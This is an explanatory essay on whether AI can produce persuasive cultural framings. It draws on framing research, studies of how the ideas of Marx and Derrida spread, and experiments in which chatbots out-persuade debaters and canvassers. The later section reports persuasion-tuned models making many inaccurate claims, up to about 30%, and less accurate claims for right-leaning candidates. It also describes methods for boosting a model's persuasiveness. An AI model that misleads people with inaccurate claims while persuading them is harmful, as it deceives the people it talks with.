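# Can AI produce cultural framings as persuasive as those of influential thinkers?

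## What would it mean for AI to match an influential thinker?

Framing is choosing what to emphasize and what to leave in the background when presenting an issue. Political scientists, sociologists and psychologists study it because people often judge the same issue differently when it is framed differently. A frame becomes a cultural framing when many people share it and use it without prompting. For example, most of a public might see disputes over protest marches as being about rights, or as being about public order. Some cultural framings began with particular people. Here, an influential thinker is someone whose framings were adopted by a wide public or by the institutions that address the issue.

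Developers build a language model by training an AI system to predict text in a very large body of human writing, then tuning it to follow instructions and converse. The writing includes speeches, sermons, editorials and advertisements, so the model learns the habits of persuasive prose, and the tuning favours answers that human raters like. A user can name a topic, a side and an audience and within seconds get a text fitted to all three. It is harder to say whether such a text can do what an influential thinker's work did, partly because a work can be influential in several different ways.

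### What a frame contains

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) proposes a single definition to replace the many loose ones used in the social sciences. Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient in a text, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can promote a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy, though a text need not include all four. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, but many sentences perform none. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news about foreign affairs. Reporters who used it presented certain civil wars abroad as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

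A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman writes that in the American debate before the war over Kuwait, political elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. News coverage then contained the two remedies the elites debated: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Few people came to favour negotiation because few heard the case for it, so politicians felt no pressure to take it up.

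Entman locates frames in four places: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the culture, which he describes as the stock of frames that people in a group commonly invoke. A language model can put a frame into a text on request, but that doesn't mean the frame will shape readers' thinking, and Entman warns researchers against assuming so when they find a frame in a text. The frame is even less likely to become part of the culture. Entman suggests what success there looks like with a point he borrows from the sociologist William Gamson about the term "affirmative action". Once most people have accepted such a term, a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood.

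### Emphasis and equivalence

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separates two quite different effects that researchers call "framing". In equivalence framing, the speaker describes the same facts in different but logically equivalent words, such as "95% employment" instead of "5% unemployment". In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there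 was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. Support for the certain option was therefore 50 points lower in the second group, although the outcomes were the same.

In emphasis framing, the speaker stresses some relevant considerations over others, and the listener gives those more weight in forming an opinion. Druckman cites work by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault on government spending for the poor. People tended to support more spending when the question presented it as a way for poor people to get ahead, and to oppose it when the question presented it as a cause of higher taxes. Both descriptions can be true, but they make different claims, so someone whose answer changes with the description has not contradicted herself, as she would have in the disease problem. Druckman concludes that people mostly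 use frames in a reasoned way, and he disagrees with scholars who take framing effects as proof that citizens are incompetent or easily manipulated.

Influential thinkers change how the public sees an issue almost entirely by emphasizing some aspects of it over others. Equivalence experiments instead test the effect of restating the same fact, such as giving a death rate in place of a survival rate. The large effects in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to what either a thinker or a language model can achieve.

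Emphasis framing can also change people's reasons for an opinion without changing the opinion itself, an effect that a count of supporters would miss. In another study that Druckman describes, Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders presented affirmative action to white Americans either as an undeserved advantage for black people or as reverse discrimination against whites. Respondents opposed the policy under both frames, but their opposition rested largely on racial considerations such as prejudice under the first frame and on how much they felt the policy threatened their own interests under the second.

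### A rally in two frames

A common example of emphasis framing concerns a rally of the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist organisation. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed each participant one of two local news stories about the rally. One story treated it as a free speech issue and the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who watched the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. A second experiment, which presented the frames through a simulated electronic news service, had the same result.

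Entman's four functions show how much can depend on that one choice. If the issue is free speech, the problem is that officials may silence people for their opinions, and the obvious remedy is to let the march go ahead, even if the marchers are repellent. If the issue is public order, the problem is a likely disturbance caused by the marchers, and a ban starts to seem prudent.

Nelson and his co-authors also examined how the effect came about. The frame changed how much importance participants attached to public order. It did not change the relative accessibility of free speech and public order, as would be expected if a story about free speech worked simply by bringing free speech to mind. Participants seem to have had both ideas available all along and to have weighed them differently after the story.

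That effect is real but limited. *Framing and Deliberation* points out that nearly all framing research of this kind gives people a single frame and then asks for their opinion, with no chance to discuss it or hear from another source. Outside the laboratory, rival frames compete for the same audience. The speaker matters too. In *Who Said What?*, Hartman and Weber (2009) studied source cues and concluded that future framing research should consider whether the speaker's identity matches the audience's, though their results with competing frames gave their hypotheses only mixed support.

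### Why a frame fits some audiences

Sociologists who study protest movements have a word for the fit between a frame and an audience: resonance. Benford and Snow (2000), who had introduced the idea in 1988, trace it to two sources, the credibility of the frame and its salience to the people whom a movement hopes to win. (Salience here means importance in those people's lives, a somewhat different thing from prominence in a text.)

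Credibility has three parts. The first is consistency, both among a movement's claims and between its claims and its conduct. Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, professed nonviolent direct action but used tactics that broke with the traditional principles of nonviolence, which reduced its chances of wider support. The second is whether people can point to something in the world as evidence for the claim. Chinese students who called for reform in 1989 could point to Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union. The evidence need not be sound as long as the audience believes it. The third is the speaker's standing, which is why peace groups invited former members of the defence establishment, including Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, to speak at their rallies.

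Salience depends on how central the frame's values are to the audience, whether the frame matches their daily experience, and whether it fits the stories people in their culture already tell, which Benford and Snow call narrative fidelity. In one of their examples, Czech women under state socialism had done both paid work and housework, and an unpopular party had imposed the goal of paid work on them. Because of this history, many of them rejected even the aim of women's equality when feminist framings that had drawn support elsewhere arrived in the 1990s.

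In *What strikes the responsive chord*, Ketelaars (2016) tested part of this among protesters. Frames that appealed to everyday life resonated more than abstract, technical or distant ones. Blaming a specific person or organisation also worked better than blaming a general actor or an intangible cause.

The theory deserves some caution. Benford and Snow qualify most of their factors with the word "hypothetically" and note that few studies have examined failed framings. If researchers look mainly at movements that succeeded, they can end up calling a framing resonant just because its movement succeeded. Ketelaars's comparison of stronger and weaker frames is less open to that objection, but it studied people who had already joined a protest.

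Even so, the list is useful for thinking about machines. A language model can choose everyday examples, name a culprit and echo a familiar national story. But the speaker's standing, and whether their actions match their words, lie outside the text. A well-known campaigner who signs a model's draft lends it her own record, which the draft would otherwise lack.

### Five tests

The question of whether AI can match an influential thinker divides into five, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

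1. Quality of writing. Do readers, including expert ones, rate the text as highly as the work of writers they admire?
2. Persuasion on one exposure. Do people who meet the message once agree with it more than a control group does? Researchers usually report a persuasive effect, the difference in average agreement between the two groups, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.
3. Originality. Was the frame new? A fresh phrase for a familiar frame does not pass. Something in the definition of the problem, the diagnosis, the judgment or the remedy has to be different from what people were already using.
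4. Spread. Do people who never saw the original text begin to use the frame unprompted?
5. Lasting change of values. An attitude is a view on a particular question, and a value is a general standard by which a person judges many questions. Passing this test means that people apply a changed standard long afterwards, including to questions that the text never raised.

An invented case shows how much the results can differ. A town councillor wants to ban delivery lorries at night and asks a language model for a newspaper column. The column argues that residents have a right to sleep that haulage firms are taking from them. The editor thinks it the best-written piece of the month. A researcher shows it to 500 residents and compares them with 500 who have not read it. Average agreement with the ban is 55 among the readers and 48 in the control group, a persuasive effect of 7 points. The column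 therefore passes the tests of quality and single-exposure persuasion.

The AI column's framing fails on originality, because campaigners against a nearby airport had been talking about a right to sleep for ten years. It also fails on spread, because over the next year nobody uses the phrase at council meetings or in the letters page, and people go on arguing about noise levels and the price of groceries. When the researcher returns after twelve months, the readers' support for the ban has fallen back to the same level as everyone else's. They also weigh rest against commerce just as the control group does when asked about late-opening bars and early refuse collection. The headline "AI column sways voters" could still have been honest, because the column did raise support at first.

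A framing can also be influential without being stylish. Gamson used "affirmative action," a flat, administrative phrase, as his example of a term with great social power.

Most of the available research concerns the test of single-exposure persuasion, and it typically measures an attitude to one policy. People can change such an attitude a great deal without changing their values. Entman cites a finding by Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock that a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The simplest explanation is that many respondents valued both liberty and health throughout, and the question determined which they applied. The rally experiment may have a similar explanation. It showed that a news story can change how much importance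 people give to public order when they judge a Klan rally. To show that their values had changed, a researcher would have to ask about strikes, football crowds and street preachers too, and ask again much later.

Saying that AI is "as effective as" a human means little without specifying which human. An average writer, such as a survey participant paid to write a short argument, is a low bar, while a professional speechwriter or champion debater is a much higher one. Historically influential thinkers are a different kind of benchmark, because later generations selected them for their success from a far larger group of people who tried to be influential and whom nobody now reads.

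That selection can mislead in both directions. Beating average writers by a few points on a survey scale is no evidence of whether a model could join the few who are remembered. But if most of a model's texts fail to spread, it has done no worse than nearly every human author. Benford and Snow report that researchers have identified only a handful of frames broad enough for many different movements to adopt, including rights, choice and injustice, although many gifted and determined people have spent their lives trying to create others.

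## How did influential thinkers' ideas spread?

Thinkers who changed how a public saw an issue usually had rivals with similar ideas. To know how much a thinker's writing contributed, we would want to see how the same writing fared under different chance circumstances. Two economists have tried to estimate this for Karl Marx. Three other researchers built a small market where they could observe it directly, but with pop songs instead of writing. Case histories are more informative about how ideas spread, but they can't show what would have happened otherwise.

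### Marx with and without a revolution

Marx died in 1883, and by the end of the century mainstream economists had largely rejected the labour theory of value, the basis of *Capital*. He is now very influential outside mainstream economics. In 2015 his *Communist Manifesto* appeared on 3,856 college syllabuses in one large database, about twice as many as the main works of Charles Darwin or Adam Smith.

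Magness and Makovi (2023), in *The Mainstreaming of Marx*, attribute the spread of Karl Marx's ideas to the Russian Revolution of 1917, when his followers seized the government of a major power. They counted 198 mentions of Marx in eleven academic journals before 1917, compared with 195 of Henry George, the American campaigner for a tax on land, and 805 of Adam Smith.

They estimated the revolution's effect using the synthetic control method, which suits an event that affects only one unit, such as a single country. The researcher combines unaffected units to build a stand-in for the affected one.

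1. Magness and Makovi listed 225 other authors, drawn from their own knowledge of the period, two readers in political philosophy, the Harvard Classics of 1909 and several German anthologies. For each name they took its yearly share of all phrases in the English-language books that Google has scanned.
2. They had software give each author a weight, so that the weighted average followed Marx's own line as closely as possible from 1878 to 1916. No weight could be negative, and the weights had to add up to one. The software also sought a mixture that resembled Marx in other ways, such as language, date of main work and whether the author was a socialist.
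3. They kept those weights fixed and calculated the average for 1917 to 1932. If c is an author's share of printed phrases and w the author's weight, synthetic Marx in year t equals w₁c₁(t) + w₂c₂(t) + … and so on through the list.
4. They read the gap between the real and the synthetic Marx after 1917 as the effect of the revolution.
5. They repeated the exercise for every other author, as though the revolution had happened to Plato or Darwin. For each they divided the average error after 1917 by the average error before it. The p-value is the share of authors whose ratio was at least as large as Marx's.

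The synthetic Marx was 52.0% Ferdinand Lassalle, a founder of German social democracy, and 28.8% Johann Karl Rodbertus, who had his own theory of surplus value. Oscar Wilde, who published an essay on socialism in 1891, made up 12.0%, Abraham Lincoln 5.6%, and three others the rest. By 1932, books named Marx about three times as often as the synthetic version predicted. Of the 193 authors for whom the software found a solution, about nine had a ratio as large as his.

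| Test | Comparison authors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| English books, 1917 | 193 | 0.047 |
| English-language newspapers, 1917 | 17 | 0 |
| German books, 1917 | 203 | 0.069 |
| French books, 1917 | 195 | 0.605 |
| English books, socialists only, 1917 | 18 | 0 |
| English books, false date of 1889 | 161 | 0.280 |

The false date is a check on the method, since a break that appeared whichever year was tested would mean little. In German books, Marx's lead shrank after the Nazis took power in 1933 and returned in the 1940s, as expected if politics drove it. French books show no effect. Magness and Makovi suggest that France already had strong socialist traditions of its own and that Marx became part of them gradually.

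They also describe how the revolution could have done this. Western newspapers that had seldom mentioned Marx hurried to explain what the Bolsheviks believed. In 1919 the Soviet state founded a Marx-Engels Institute, which worked with the new Frankfurt Institute of Social Research on a collected edition. A state publisher later became the main translator of Marx's works. *The German Ideology* first appeared in 1932 as part of the collected edition, so some of the writing that later scholars admired Marx for reached them because a government paid to print it.

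### Objections to the Marx study

Francis (2024), in *Should We Quantify Karl Marx?*, replied that back issues of the journal that published the study show economists knew Marx well in the decade before 1917. Francis also argued that no mixture of other authors can stand in for Marx. Magness and Makovi (2024), in *In Defense of Synthetic Karl Marx*, answered that Francis's counts from the JSTOR journal archive contained duplicates.

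Part of the dispute is about including Lincoln, because averaging a very famous man with several obscure ones can produce a line that matches Marx's even though none of them resembles him. In a further reply, *Synthetic Karl Marx and His Clumsy Critic* (2025), Magness and Makovi point to two tests that avoid this problem, one limited to socialists and the other to authors whom books had named between half and twice as often as Marx. The 1917 break appeared in both. They emphasize that the socialists-only test gave a p-value of exactly zero, but with 18 authors this means only that none of the 18 had a larger break, and a single exception would have raised it to 0.056. Their two other ways of combining the yearly results gave p-values of 0.084 and 0.059 for the same test. The socialists-only test therefore answers the complaint about Lincoln but doesn't make the main finding much more certain.

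Francis had meanwhile argued in *From Synthetic Marx to Synthetic Kafka* (2025) that the method does not suit the question. His opponents say he also found a jump after 1917 for the novelist Thomas Mann, who owed nothing to Lenin. They attribute Mann's rise to a separate event about seven years later.

A more serious difficulty is how to interpret the break. Durlauf, Gauthier and Parent (2025) argue in *Marx's Fame* that the same data are equally consistent with the view that Marx is prominent because of the substance of his ideas, and they call the claim about the revolution unproven. Both explanations could be true, because Lenin and his party had read Marx and chosen him over Lassalle and Rodbertus. If they chose him for what he wrote, then part of the revolution's effect is an indirect effect of his writing. Synthetic control can date the break and estimate its size, but it can't show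 how much of it is due to Marx's ideas.

Counting how often a thinker is named can understate how far their ideas have spread, because a frame that spreads fully may lose its author's name on the way. Someone can talk about "class" in a pub, for example, without naming Marx. John Ganz, in *An Attempt at Intellectual Fraud, Pt. 2*, observes that nobody mentions Newton every time they speak of gravity, and that Marx's concepts run through the work of the sociologist Max Weber, who rarely names him.

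Magness and Makovi think that without the Russian Revolution, Marx would still have been studied, but as a more specialised subject, one socialist among several. Their evidence supports a large rise after 1917 in how often English and German books named him, and makes the revolution the most likely trigger. Nobody has measured how much the use of his ideas rose too.

### Derrida in two countries

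The French philosopher Jacques Derrida became known in the late 1960s for deconstruction, a way of reading that looks for the oppositions a text depends on and shows how the text itself unsettles them. Most readers find his work difficult. Lamont (1987), in *How to Become a Dominant French Philosopher*, asked how such a theory could gain legitimacy in cultural markets as different as France and the United States.

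She answered that his work fitted different institutions in each country. In France, where academic philosophy was shrinking, Derrida wrote for a wider cultivated public that followed intellectual journals. He also had the right training. La Vie des idées' *Derrida and the Marginality of the French Intellectual* recounts that he was one of the very few students to win a place at the École Normale Supérieure, the small Paris school that educated much of the French intellectual elite. American philosophers mostly ignored him, but literature departments took him up, led by well-placed critics at Yale such as Paul de Man and J. Hillis Miller. At the time, literary scholars wanted new methods and journal editors wanted articles that used them.

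Lamont gave the writing some role in the spread of Derrida's ideas. His work carried a recognisable label, it was difficult enough to confer distinction on those who mastered it, and a critic could apply it to almost any book. A doctoral student could deconstruct Wordsworth one year and Melville the next. These features of the content made his ideas useful to other people's careers, which is quite different from making them true or beautifully put.

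She studied a single case, and she chose it because Derrida succeeded. A valuable comparison would be a French philosopher who had the same schooling and an equally portable method but whom no American department adopted. Such people are hard to find because they are little known.

### Who passes ideas on, and how many can be heard

The Yale critics did a job that the economist Friedrich Hayek had described decades earlier. In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), he asked why socialism, which he opposed, had won over so much of educated opinion. He argued that it began with theorists, not workers, and reached the public through what he called "professional secondhand dealers in ideas". He meant journalists and teachers above all, but also clergymen, broadcasters, novelists and cartoonists, as well as scientists and doctors whom people trust on subjects outside their expertise. In his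 view, these people didn't need to be original or know any one subject deeply. They needed to speak and write readily on many subjects and to meet new ideas a little before their audience did.

In Hayek's account, these dealers also decide which opinions and facts reach the public and from what angle. They judge a new idea largely by how well it fits the general picture of the world they already regard as modern. He thought that once the more active dealers accept an idea, its wider acceptance follows almost automatically. An original thinker who wants influence therefore has to persuade the dealers first and may wait a generation to see the result.

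Hayek offered no data, and he wrote as a partisan who hoped liberals would copy the socialists' patience. But his account fits the Marx case. The reporters who explained Bolshevism to American readers in 1917 and 1918 were what he called "secondhand dealers in ideas", and most of their readers would never open *Capital*.

Even willing intermediaries can't spread every thinker's ideas. In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), the sociologist Randall Collins traced networks of teachers, pupils and rivals among philosophers from ancient Greece, China and India to modern Europe. He concluded that in any period about three to six schools of thought can hold enough attention to last beyond a generation or two, which he called the law of small numbers. The number has a lower limit because thinkers make their names by disagreeing and so need opponents, and an upper limit because listeners can follow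 only so many positions in a dispute. When too many schools compete, some fail to recruit pupils and either merge or die out. Collins also found that the most eminent philosophers tended to have personal ties to other eminent philosophers, often as pupils or rivals.

On this view, thinkers compete for a limited number of places as well as for agreement, so good work can fail because the places are full. Late nineteenth-century socialism looks like such a contest, since followers of Marx, Lassalle, Proudhon, Bakunin and George all sought the same recruits. Magness and Makovi suspect that Soviet backing for Marx pushed the others out.

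Collins's exact numbers are less reliable than the mechanism he describes. He judged eminence by how much attention later scholars gave each philosopher, and historians also have limited space, so some schools that seem to have died out may only have been dropped from the textbooks.

### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts directly tested what happens when the same works compete again from the start, which the evidence above does not show. Their study, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), is usually known as the Music Lab experiment. They set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download any they liked.

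The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to see only the names of the bands and songs. They assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so the differences between them came from chance and from people following one another. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the visitors who saw no counts.

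They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices much more noticeable. When visitors could see the counts, popular songs took a larger share of all downloads, and which songs became most popular varied more from world to world. Both effects were stronger with the ranked column.

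Quality still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Watts later wrote in *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007), a New York Times article, that a song among the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing among the top five for downloads. A song ranked 26th for quality came first in one world and 40th in another.

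In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted a popularity ranking of songs partway through, so that new visitors saw the least popular songs presented as the favourites. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, but the very best songs climbed back up the ranking over time.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to ideas. Listening to a song took three minutes and downloading it was free, whereas a person who takes up a political idea can lose friends or a job. People also argue about ideas, which might expose bad ones in a way that download counts never expose dull songs. That would make the fate of ideas more predictable than that of songs. But the Music Lab had no publishers, professors or governments, and its visitors didn't talk to one another. Intellectual life has more ways to amplify an early lead, and much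 more time for them to work. The experiment does show that a large difference in success doesn't require an equally large difference in merit, and that we can't tell how small the difference in merit was by looking back at the winner.

### How much content explains

The opposite view is that great works spread because of their content. The economist Branko Milanovic defends a moderate form of this view in *die karl marx frage*. He accepts that the October Revolution accounts for much of Marx's fame, but argues that thinkers such as Marx, Ricardo and Adam Smith stay relevant because readers find that their systems explain present troubles.

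Translation offers one way to look at the effect of the writing itself, because it changes who can read a work without changing the argument. Pietrini (2024), in *The dissemination of Marx in England*, applied the synthetic control method to an earlier period and found a break in English mentions of Marx in 1886. This was close to when the first volume of *Capital* appeared in English, and three decades before the Bolsheviks took power. The finding doesn't prove that the argument won readers over, but it suggests that access to the text mattered.

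Researchers have found clearer effects of content in shorter texts. Gehring and Grigoletto (2025) studied 1.15 million American tweets about climate policy from 2010 to 2021, using language models to identify which characters each tweet presented as heroes, villains or victims. Tweets that cast characters in these roles spread further than comparable neutral ones, even after accounting for differences between authors and for emotional language. Hero roles were associated with 56% more spread and villain roles with 152% more. This fits what Ketelaars found about specific culprits among protesters.

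Three experiments with 3,000 participants also tested the effect of a single exposure. Readers changed their beliefs about the characters and remembered the characters and their roles better, but they did not remember facts better or change their support for specific policies.

Prominence and content are hard to separate in data on sharing, since editors promote what they expect readers to like. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2012) controlled for how prominently each newspaper article had been featured. Articles that stirred readers up still spread more, while sad ones, which tend to leave people subdued, spread less. Experiments supported a causal link between emotion and sharing.

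Content therefore affects how ideas spread, and an author can aim for some of those effects. But a tweet's spread over a few days is very different from a doctrine's spread over fifty years, where even close rivals can end up with very different influence. Rodbertus had a theory of exploitation so similar to Marx's that Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, had to defend Marx against a charge of plagiarism. Leading economists of the 1890s gave the two men roughly equal credit, but Marx later became far more influential. Differences in their writing may explain part of this, since Marx also offered a theory of revolution and Rodbertus worked through the Prussian national assembly, but they can hardly explain all of it.

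### What an author can control

An author can make a work good enough to be considered and give it features that help others use it, such as a clear label, a culprit, or a method that works on new cases. The author has much less say over who adopts it, and almost none over whether a sympathetic party takes over a country. A fair comparison of a language model's text with *Capital* would therefore treat Marx's book as unknown, as it was before the institute, the translators and the newspaper explainers helped spread it.

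If chance decides among works of similar quality, someone who can publish a thousand essays has more chances to succeed than someone who can publish ten, and a model can easily write a thousand. But if Collins is right that attention is limited, producing many more competent framings would mostly raise the number that fail, and the advantage would go to people who already have pupils, editors or a party to spread one. A model that millions of people consult about public questions is in a different position because it can select and pass on other people's ideas every day, the work Hayek assigned to journalists and teachers.

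## Can AI out-persuade skilled humans in conversation?

In Hayek's account, journalists and teachers win people over partly by talking to them, and a chatbot can hold the same conversation with a million people. Nearly all research on how well chatbots persuade measures the effect of a single exposure. In studies up to early 2025, language models were on average about as persuasive as people. Newer models in longer conversations have done better, and in 2026 they beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

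### The early comparisons

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that models and humans were, on average, almost equally persuasive. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies that tested models directly against human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled result was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.09.

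The individual results varied a good deal, though, and about three quarters of that variation was more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain it by model type, topic and format together, and in that analysis models did much better in conversations than with static messages. But the analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise. It also ranked the old GPT-3 family above GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

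The main limitation is the age of the evidence. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a static message. The finding of rough parity mostly applies to short texts by models that developers have since replaced.

At that point, it wasn't clear that conversation helped. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

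### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* later that year, had a different result. It included three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Others instead read a 200-word message, which raised agreement by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 raised agreement by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than their written messages did.

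The researchers found that larger models were more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in training computing adding about 1.6 points. Later tuning could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart but thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also tuned models for persuasion. In the most successful method, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would change the person's mind, then picked the best one. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of freely available models, which had started at 7.3. It made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so an organisation without much money could have a model about as persuasive as a leading company's from the previous year. Giving the model personal information about the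 participant added less than half a point.

The researchers also compared persuasion strategies by giving the model one of eight instructions at random in each conversation. The simplest instruction, to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.3 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised that to 10.6. Two well-known techniques did worse than the simplest instruction: moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which means listening without judgment and exchanging personal experiences.

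The moral reframing result is directly relevant to framing, because a large part of what influential thinkers do is choose which value an issue is about. These models persuaded less when told to use moral reframing, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that this doesn't show the technique is weak when a person uses it. People may, for example, find an appeal to their values less convincing if they sense little empathy behind it.

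The successful conditions all had high information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, information density explained 44% of the differences in persuasive effect.

The models also tended to make more errors when they made more claims. Overall, 81% of their claims were rated accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. The study estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage combined would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

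But the errors don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, the errors appear because a model told to give more facts runs short of accurate ones.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations about candidates during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. They estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one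 percentage point.

Views of Trump and Harris were hard to move, probably because people already knew so much about both candidates. A similar experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, produced effects of more than 10 points. In the candidate experiments, talking about policy worked better than talking about personality, and using facts was again among the best predictors of success. But across countries and models, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones.

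Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The effects therefore don't depend on hiding the attempt, but people who have agreed to hear a case may be more open to it than voters who haven't.

Comparing these effects with those of advertisements in other studies is risky, because the participants and questions differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested both in one experiment. Some Americans watched a 30-to-60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the proposal with one of four models. The video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3.

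On a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault made the advertisement appear as a blank page. The researchers instead used an estimate from their own earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The estimate was 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the models.

These figures look larger than those in the other studies partly because they count supporters. Someone who moves from neutral to mild support counts as a full convert here, but would move only part of the way along a 100-point scale. The study also compared a short video with a conversation in which the model typically wrote over 600 words. A campaign could use the result to estimate what it might gain by replacing the video with the conversation, but the result doesn't show whether the model argued better than the person in the video.

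### Debaters, tournament winners and canvassers

The strongest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June and revised in November. It covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 people to be persuaded were online survey participants who weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AIs were leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three experiments the researchers told every model to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the *Science* study.

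Each conversation was about one of ten British policy proposals and lasted between two and ten turns, with a median of six turns and 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposal before and after on three 100-point scales, which the researchers averaged. The control group also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral topic, so any change caused merely by talking to a chatbot or answering the same question twice should appear in both groups and cancel out when they are compared.

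The researchers recruited three groups to compete with the AI: ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, practised on real participants, and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The canvassers received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour, plus a chance at the bonuses.

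| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

In the experiments with debaters, AI shifted attitudes by 13.9 points compared with the control group, and the debaters had roughly two thirds of that effect. Skill made a difference, since the debaters came closer to the AI than anyone else did. But their effect was still closer to that of ordinary people than to the AI's.

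No individual persuader did better than the AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much persuaders within each group differed in persuasiveness and found very little variation. This matters because influential thinkers are by definition exceptional. If persuasive talent varied enormously, a few of the world-class debaters might be expected to stand far above the rest, and none did. This evidence is limited, though, because each debater had only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's ability well, and 56 debaters are a small sample for finding a very rare talent.

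### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points in the second experiment. The researchers had built a coaching tool that let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. In the first experiment, the debaters may have lost because they were new to persuading strangers by text. Their practice conversations had given them no feedback on how persuasive they were.

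Seeing the AI's replies helped the debaters only a little because they couldn't write anything similar in time. After coaching, their messages went from 54 words to 59, and their reply time went from 95 seconds to 110. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second. Over six messages, the AI would write nearly 1,800 words and a coached debater about 350.

So the researchers also tried the reverse and held the AI to a human pace. They delayed its replies to match the debaters' times, which was simple enough, but models don't reliably obey an instruction to write 51 words. The researchers therefore changed the instruction each day to correct for earlier errors. If E is the debaters' average length, M the model's average so far and p the share of the planned conversations already completed, the day's target was:

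(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

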